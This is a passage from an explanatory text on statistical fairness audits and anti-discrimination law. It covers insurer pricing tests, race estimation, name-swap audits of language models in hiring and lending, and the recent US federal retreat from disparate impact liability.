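An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap, and the firm passes unless the measured gap is statistically significant. A firm can therefore pass despite a large gap if the sample is small, or fail because of a trivial gap if the sample is very large.

Huang and Hooker reverse the burden of proof with equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. They start by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, and the firm passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. If the whole interval lies outside, the firm fails. Otherwise, there is not enough information to decide. With a tolerance of $18, a firm with an interval from $6 to $14 passes, although an ordinary test would report a significant gap. A firm with an interval from −$20 to $40 doesn't pass, although an ordinary test would find no significant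 gap.

The Illinois insurers had to meet two tolerances drawn from regulatory practice. The price gap could be at most 5% of the $370 average premium, or about $18.50, and the price ratio had to be between 0.80 and 1.25. None of the 34 insurers met both. Their ratios ran from 1.09 to 1.43, so at the average premium, drivers in minority zip codes would pay $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes with comparable losses.

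The 5% tolerance decided the outcome for 17 of the 34 insurers, which had intervals entirely within the ratio limits and failed only on the dollar limit. Reversing the burden of proof made no difference, because an ordinary test also finds a significant gap at all 34. The insurers are not 34 independent cases. For example, State Farm's two companies have identical results.

The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis. It objected mainly that the state's loss figure combines all insurers and is a poor substitute for each company's own estimate of risk. If a company's customers in minority zip codes cost it more than the state average suggests, part of its pricing gap may reflect risk. The loss figures date from 2012 to 2014, but the quotes are from 2017. Huang and Hooker accept these limits and offer the data as an illustration of their method, not as proof that any insurer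 discriminated.

The gap between drivers is also smaller than the gap between zip codes, because a white driver in a minority zip code gets the same quote as a Black neighbour. Suppose drivers in minority zip codes pay $80 more, and 40% of minority drivers but 5% of white drivers live there. Minority drivers then pay only $28 more on average than white drivers (0.35 × $80). The data cover only one kind of driver, and they record quotes rather than sales. The verdict also depends on L, as it did for the bank. If zip code counted as relevant, there would be nothing left to compare.

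### The coefficient-shift test

Huang and Hooker also tested for proxies, using an idea from Pope and Sydnor. They fitted the price equation without S, then with S, and checked whether the coefficient on a suspected proxy W changed. A change supposedly meant that W had been carrying some of the influence of S. They used the state's loss figure as W because it was the only candidate in the data.

The two coefficients come from the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one subtracts them. Huang and Hooker say that standard practice ignores this and adds the two variances as if the estimates were independent. Their formula subtracts the shared part:

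variance of the shift = variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × covariance.

This reduced the standard errors by 92% on average. All 34 shifts were statistically significant with the new formula, whereas none were with the old one. Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer only if the coefficient also changed by more than 10%, which was true of 16. They twice write that the correction identified 17 insurers, but the company-by-company results support only the counts of 34 and 16. The 17 may come from an earlier draft.

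The 34 significant shifts add little to the parity results. By the omitted-variable formula given earlier, each insurer's shift equals β × d, where β is its gap from the parity test and d is how fast S rises with W when the other features stay fixed. Since d depends only on the zip codes, it is the same for every insurer, about 0.09 based on the published figures. Each shift is therefore about 9% of the insurer's parity gap, and any error in d affects all 34 results.

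This also casts doubt on the new standard errors. Metropolitan Property & Casualty's parity gap is about 11 times its standard error, but the paper's ratio for the shift is almost 16. A fixed multiple of an estimate can't be more certain than the estimate. The shifts would still be significant if d were taken as known, because all 34 parity gaps are at least seven standard errors from zero.

The 10% rule can also give odd results:

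| | Implied yearly gap | Change in the coefficient on losses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 7.4% | No |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison Property & Casualty | $34 | 7.8% | No |

USAA Casualty has a much smaller gap than State Farm, but its prices respond less to the loss figure, so a small shift is a larger percentage of its coefficient.

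A more basic problem is that the test uses prices instead of claims. The insurer from the section on proxies has a blind model that charges 11.5 + 5W in hundreds of dollars, where W = 1 for the city centre. Of the $500 surcharge for the centre, $300 comes from the effect of S. An auditor who regresses price on W finds a coefficient of 5. Adding S leaves that coefficient unchanged and gives S a coefficient of zero, because W already determines every price. The shift is therefore zero, and the insurer passes the test.

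If the auditor fits claims instead of prices, the coefficient on W falls from 5 to 2 when S is added, which reveals the $300. The US Federal Trade Commission used models of claims costs this way in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores stand in for race. When the auditor fits prices, the coefficient shifts only if the audit lacks features that the insurer uses or the insurer's formula isn't linear. Better data can therefore make this price test less likely to detect a proxy. The 16 flags justify investigating those insurers' claims data, but they don't establish that the loss figure is a proxy for race.

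### When S has to be guessed

Many auditors don't know who belongs to which group. US law generally bars lenders from recording race except for mortgages. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often choose not to disclose such information. Auditors then estimate race from names and addresses. US regulators relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and the method drew heavy criticism.

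The common method combines surname and address with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A woman with that surname lives in a zip code that is home to 2% of the state's Black residents and 0.5% of its white residents. Multiplying the two percentages for each race gives 0.008 for Black and 0.003 for white, so she has a 73% chance (0.008/0.011) of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race, which fails when relatives live near one another.

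Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how guessing people's race affects a fairness audit. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race, with average car-insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. They then replaced each voter's reported race with the most likely race given their first name, surname and address. Of the voters this method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. It also labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

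The table shows how much more each group paid a month than white voters, in dollars.

| | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column assumes that everyone pays the average for their true group, in which case wrong labels always shrink the gap here. Some voters labelled Black are actually white, so the voters with that label would pay an average of only $2.08 more than voters who are truly white. Some voters labelled white are not white, so the voters with that label would pay an average of $0.37 more than voters who are truly white. The gap between the two labelled groups would therefore be $1.71.

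With the real premiums, guessed race gave a larger gap than reported race did. The guesses depend on address, so they often label white residents of mainly Black areas as Black and Black residents of mainly white areas as white. Premiums also depend on address, so the audit partly compares areas with high premiums to areas with low ones. Holding age, sex and local economic conditions fixed doesn't remove the error. The gap for Black voters is then $2.27 with guessed race and $1.74 with reported race.

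In this dataset, race can affect premiums only through zip code, age and sex, so errors linked to address may matter more than they would for a lender. But the direction of the error is hard to predict. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies that found overestimates and loan studies that found underestimates. They suggest that a trusted third party hold the data on race, so an audit can use it without the insurer seeing it. Guesses are also unreliable for repairing a model. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report that correcting predictions with a guessed S generally fails to achieve demographic parity.

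### Swapping names on applications

Language models allow a simpler experiment, because an auditor can submit as many invented applications as needed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager deciding whether to call a candidate. For each of 6,006 real job adverts, they wrote four pairs of profiles. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans.

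This design avoids the difficulties of the earlier audits. Every candidate has an exact match, and the auditor chooses S instead of guessing it. Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't apply either, because the auditor knows how S relates to everything else in the profile.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. A large field experiment with human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the testing of 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

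Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of the models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. They can't confirm this from the audit, because they compared finished models and not training methods. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, though employers might leave it on.

The average gap understates how often a name mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for the two candidates in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It preferred the white-sounding name in 953 of them and the Black-sounding one in 443, and the difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, which is the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 3.01 points but gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since two white-sounding names might also get different answers.

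*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in nearly a million résumé summaries. Changing the candidate's name left the facts in a summary largely the same but sometimes changed the praise or criticism, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so an audit of average gaps might miss the effect.

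Results also depend on the format of the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical applications. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as race or sex did. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, whose thousands of pairs per model could reveal gaps of less than one point.

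A name may also signal social class, so some auditors state race outright. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) did this with five models that set mortgage rates. It reports that when the prompt also gave income, credit score and loan details, four of the five models had a larger racial gap in rates than an earlier mortgage study had found with similar features held fixed. Stating race removes the ambiguity of names, but real applications seldom include an explicit statement of race, and a model may respond to it differently.

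### Effects that a swap leaves out

Swapping the name on an application isolates the name's direct effect on the decision. In conditional parity terms, L contains everything else in the application. A model that isn't given names always passes this test, even if it rejects everyone from a minority neighbourhood, because both applications in each pair have the same address.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform whose model doesn't use race or gender, so swapping either would not change its results. But the model still overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so women paid too much for the risk they posed and Black borrowers paid too little. Coots and colleagues could see this only because they had data on how the loans turned out. They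 also found that giving the model race and gender would correct the errors, though it would then no longer be blind to those features.

Language models can infer S from more than a name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews evidence that models make racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, and that a résumé's prose can reveal a person's identity even after the identifying details are removed. An auditor could swap these signals too, for example by rewriting a personal statement in another dialect. But the new version may also seem more or less formal, or better or worse argued, so the auditor has to decide which of those differences belong to S and which to L.

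## How discrimination law draws the line

Auditors can choose which features to hold fixed, but judges must apply legal rules about which reasons justify a difference. In the United States, those rules depend on whether the complaint is about disparate treatment or disparate impact.

### Three steps in a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. In the Duke Power case of 1971, the Supreme Court held that it also covers neutral practices that exclude one group without good reason, and Congress wrote this doctrine into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a case:

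1. The worker shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

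The first step resembles demographic parity, applied to a single practice. By a common rule of thumb, a disparity is serious if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths (80%) of another's. If an employer hired at the bank's approval rates from the loan example, group B's overall rate would be 66% of group A's (46% against 70%), which is below the threshold. The ratio would be 86% among high earners and 74% among low earners, so only the low earners' ratio would be below 80%, although the gap is 12 percentage points in both income bands.

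Even at this step, courts hold relevant features fixed. In 1989 the Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination just because an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly non-white and its other workers were mostly white. The Court said the racial makeup of the other jobs should be compared with that of the people qualified for them. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, notes that analysts may also control for location, type of job, performance, education and seniority. But they can't control for the practice in dispute, such as Duke Power's diploma rule.

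The second step is most like choosing L, since it determines whether the employer has a good reason for the difference. However, the employer has to justify the whole practice, not only the feature behind it. A construction firm might prove that strength matters without proving that applicants need a score of 90 when 70 would do. Conditional parity accepts either cut-off, as long as men and women of equal strength are treated equally.

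Conditional parity has no counterpart to the third step. Fagan imagines an employer filling 100 jobs with a model that predicts how much each applicant will add to profits. When the model uses undergraduate major, it selects 60 men and 40 women. Without major, it selects 50 of each, and the projected profit is $20 million either way. If major is in L and accounts for the whole difference, the first model satisfies conditional parity. The employer would still have to drop major under the third step, because the projected profit is the same without it.

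### Disparate treatment

In a disparate treatment claim, the worker has to show that the employer treated someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Business necessity is not a defence. The statute has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

A neutral feature generally supports such a claim only if someone chose it for its effect on a group. At least 98% of veterans in Massachusetts were men when the Supreme Court heard a constitutional challenge to the state's preference for veterans in public jobs in 1979, but the Court upheld the preference because the state had not adopted it to exclude women. Sometimes the purpose is too obvious to need separate proof, as with a tax on wearing yarmulkes, which the Court has said "is a tax on Jews".

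A model's fitting procedure has no such purpose. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars therefore think a US designer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving out S, unless the designer deliberately picks proxies to disadvantage a group.

The ban on disparate treatment also limits how an employer can correct a disparity. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. A bank or employer that meets conditional parity by setting a different cut-off for each race faces the same objection. The law is less clear on methods that use S only while training a model. Fagan cites the law professor Pauline Kim, who argues that some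 ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination, and Jason Bent, who argues that race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action.

### Features inextricably linked to sex or religion

Direct discrimination in the EU and the UK is broader than disparate treatment. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, explain that in UK law a claimant need not prove a hostile motive. A decision can also be direct discrimination if it rests on a feature inextricably linked to S, even when nobody considered S itself.

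Pregnancy is the leading example. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer turned down a pregnant applicant, and the EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. No man had applied, so there was nobody to compare her with in a test of conditional parity. Even if men had applied, none would have been comparable if pregnancy were in L, because none could have been pregnant.

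A British case from the same year, *James v Eastleigh*, involved a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy satisfied conditional parity given retirement status, but the court found direct sex discrimination. UK judges now look for an "exact correspondence" between the feature and the characteristic. Everyone who loses out because of the feature must have the characteristic, but the feature need not harm everyone who has it. The pool's policy met this test because it disadvantaged only men, even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64.

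The Court of Justice has been less strict. In 2021 it ruled that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. Large signs don't correspond exactly to religion, since someone might also wear a large political badge.

Weerts and colleagues suggest a rule that fits these cases: the criterion would not have disadvantaged the person but for the protected characteristic. A Muslim woman could say that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. A statistical association between the criterion and the characteristic isn't enough. The courts have never stated this rule, so it is an interpretation of their decisions.

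To apply it to a model, Weerts and colleagues use proxy capacity and proxy use. To have proxy capacity, a feature must be inextricably linked to S. In the Adult census data, "husband" and "wife" almost certainly meet this condition because which word applies depends on a person's sex. Coming from Laos probably doesn't, although all 23 people from Laos in the data were categorized as "Asian or Pacific Islander". The sample is tiny, and the Court of Justice held in 2017 that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

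A decision uses a sensitive feature only if the feature significantly influenced the worse treatment, though it need not have been the main cause. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a woman dismissed from her job at a women-only gym for stealing from the changing room. She had access to the room only because she was a woman, but her sex was not why the gym dismissed her.

The bank's postcode would not count as inextricably linked, because a fifth of group A also lives in the south. It is less clear how courts would treat many features that together reveal S. Weerts and colleagues therefore offer their framework as a way to find likely violations, and warn against using it to certify a model as lawful.

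### When a justification is possible

Indirect discrimination is lawful if the rule that causes it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a ride-hailing company whose face-recognition system makes more errors for some groups might argue that it has no other practical way to keep passengers safe. Direct discrimination can rarely be justified, although age is an important exception. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps predict claims.

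The classification therefore determines whether a feature can enter L. An insurer may defend a price based on postcode by showing that it reflects real risk and that the effect on a minority is proportionate. The same evidence generally can't justify a price based on sex or on a feature inextricably linked to it.

Since 2024, UK law has also let people outside the disadvantaged group complain about indirect discrimination if the same rule puts them at the same disadvantage. A comparison between groups would overlook these people. If the bank were British and its use of postcodes were unlawful, southerners from group A could complain as well as those from group B.

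### Choosing the tool with the weakest proxies

Fagan proposes a test that could apply to any proxy, however weak its link to S. Under this test, if two tools achieve a lawful goal equally well, the decision-maker should use the one with the weaker total proxy power. This turns the third step of a disparate impact case into a comparison between models.

Fagan's simplest example is a bank that predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts an applicant has. Each feature explains half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all of the variation and the other two features explain none, so they were only proxies for divorce. If the applicant's military service predicted defaults equally well and had no connection with marital status, the bank would have to use military service instead. Fagan admits that such a replacement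 is unlikely, because another good predictor would probably be correlated with marital status.

He suggests two ways to measure proxy power. The first is to multiply each feature's correlation with S by the share of the outcome that the feature explains, and add up the results. The second is to add S to the finished model and measure how much more of the outcome the model explains. Suppose a model based on applicants' devices and email addresses explains 65% of the variation in repayment, and adding race raises this to 70%, so its proxy power is 5 points. If adding race to a model based on credit scores raises the figure by more than 5 points, the bank should choose the first model.

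The second measure can favour a model that relies on proxies. The bank that used surnames and joint accounts could already explain all of the variation in defaults, so adding marital status would not raise the figure. Its proxy power would be zero, the best possible score, even though both features worked only as stand-ins for marital status. The first measure would correctly give it a high score. Fagan warns that both measures can be inaccurate, but this error is serious because a model scores better the more completely its proxies replace S.

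For close cases, he suggests a cap on proxy power, such as 5 points. Courts would ignore differences between models below the cap, and employers could stop searching once they had a model that met it. Plaintiffs would still have to find the better alternative, but they would need access to the defendant's data.

Fagan's test requires someone to choose the goal, though not L. Loan repayment is easy to define and measure, but Harvard's stated aim of training future leaders isn't, so nobody could say which of two admissions models served it better.

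### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Lending policy has moved in the same direction. The rules that Fagan describes, from 2023, allowed a practice with a disparate effect only if it served a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation.

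On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been applying disparate impact unconstitutionally. In its view, liability for unequal results pressures employers to make decisions by race, as New Haven did. The office would therefore use disparities only to uncover probable intentional discrimination.

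At the second step, the employer would then only have to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. The office would presume that background checks, aptitude tests and even high-school graduation requirements are related to the job. Only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the work could lead to liability.

In conditional parity terms, this widens L. Under the 1971 ruling, Duke Power had to prove that diplomas mattered for the work before it could defend itself by comparing employees with the same schooling. Under the office's reading, diplomas would count as relevant from the start. Since a diploma probably predicts performance at least slightly in most jobs, few employees could show that the requirement had no plausible purpose.

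The office distinguishes the Duke Power case by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court had accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, and ruled against it anyway.

The third step would become harder for workers too. They would have to prove that an alternative is just as effective for the employer, taking cost into account, and the employer would win if this was reasonably debatable. Fagan imagines a proxy that raises annual profit by $100 per employee but makes the workforce very unbalanced by sex. He suggests that courts might treat options that differ so little as practically equivalent. On the office's reading, the $100 could be enough to defeat the claim.

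The office adds the words "equally effective", in square brackets, to the statute's description of this step, relying partly on the salmon cannery ruling. But Congress tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that ruling. The office's position has some support from a 1988 Supreme Court opinion that also uses the phrase, but a majority of the justices did not join that opinion.

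In a reply, Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). The three steps support their first point, since an employer with a large disparity wins if its practice is necessary and there is no better alternative. The New Haven case shows that employers can face real pressure, but also that courts already punish those who respond by discriminating. The Supreme Court left open in that case whether disparate impact liability is constitutional.

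The opinion does not bind the courts. A lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, points out that the opinion changed neither the statute nor the regulations, so workers can still sue. But they will get less help from the government, because the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines require an employer to validate any selection procedure that has a disparate effect, for example by showing that test scores predict performance, so employers need evidence before they can treat a score as relevant. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the burden, counting 34 essential items of documentation for one kind of validation study. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact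 Guidance* reported in autumn 2026 that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and other agencies could continue to use the guidelines.

On October 8, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). If courts also presume that criminal records are relevant, employers will find it easier to defend using arrest records, which partly reflect where police patrol.

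Data on S may become scarcer as well. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a 1966 requirement that companies with at least 100 employees report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten broad job categories. These categories are too coarse to test conditional parity for a particular job, but the reports can show where to look. The EEOC considers the reports unnecessary for enforcing the law and thinks they may encourage discrimination.

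In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that disparate impact matters more as employers adopt AI. Burrows notes that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A worker will struggle to prove a discriminatory motive if nobody knows why the system rejected them, but a disparate impact claim can start from the system's results.

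### State insurance rules and the Workday case

States regulate most insurance in the US, and some have developed their own tests for insurers' models. A 2021 Colorado law restricts the use of outside consumer data and models that disadvantage a protected group. The disadvantage is unlawful if it exceeds what a reasonable correlation with insurance losses and costs would explain. This is similar to holding expected claims fixed, because prices may differ between groups only as much as costs do.

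In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator circulated draft testing rules for life insurers. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approvals and premiums across racial groups while holding fixed a short list of features, such as age and tobacco use. A difference of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would lead to further testing. The draft prevented insurers from choosing an L that suited them, but the results would still depend on estimates of race, which have the errors described in the previous section.

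New York's insurance regulator issued guidance in July 2024 that follows the three steps of a disparate impact case. An insurer should check whether its model disproportionately affects a protected group, look for a legitimate explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory alternative. The insurer has to take all three steps itself, whereas under Title VII the worker has to prove the disparity and find the alternative. Fagan doubts that companies will search hard for alternatives to their own models, so the guidance's effect depends largely on how closely the regulator checks their work.

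*Mobley v. Workday* is an early test of how the law applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed his claim to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025 the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

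The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, so its reading of Title VII does not extend to the age claim. But the age-discrimination statute already has a looser test than business necessity. Even if the software disadvantages older applicants, the defendant can win by showing that the disparity rests on a reasonable factor other than age.
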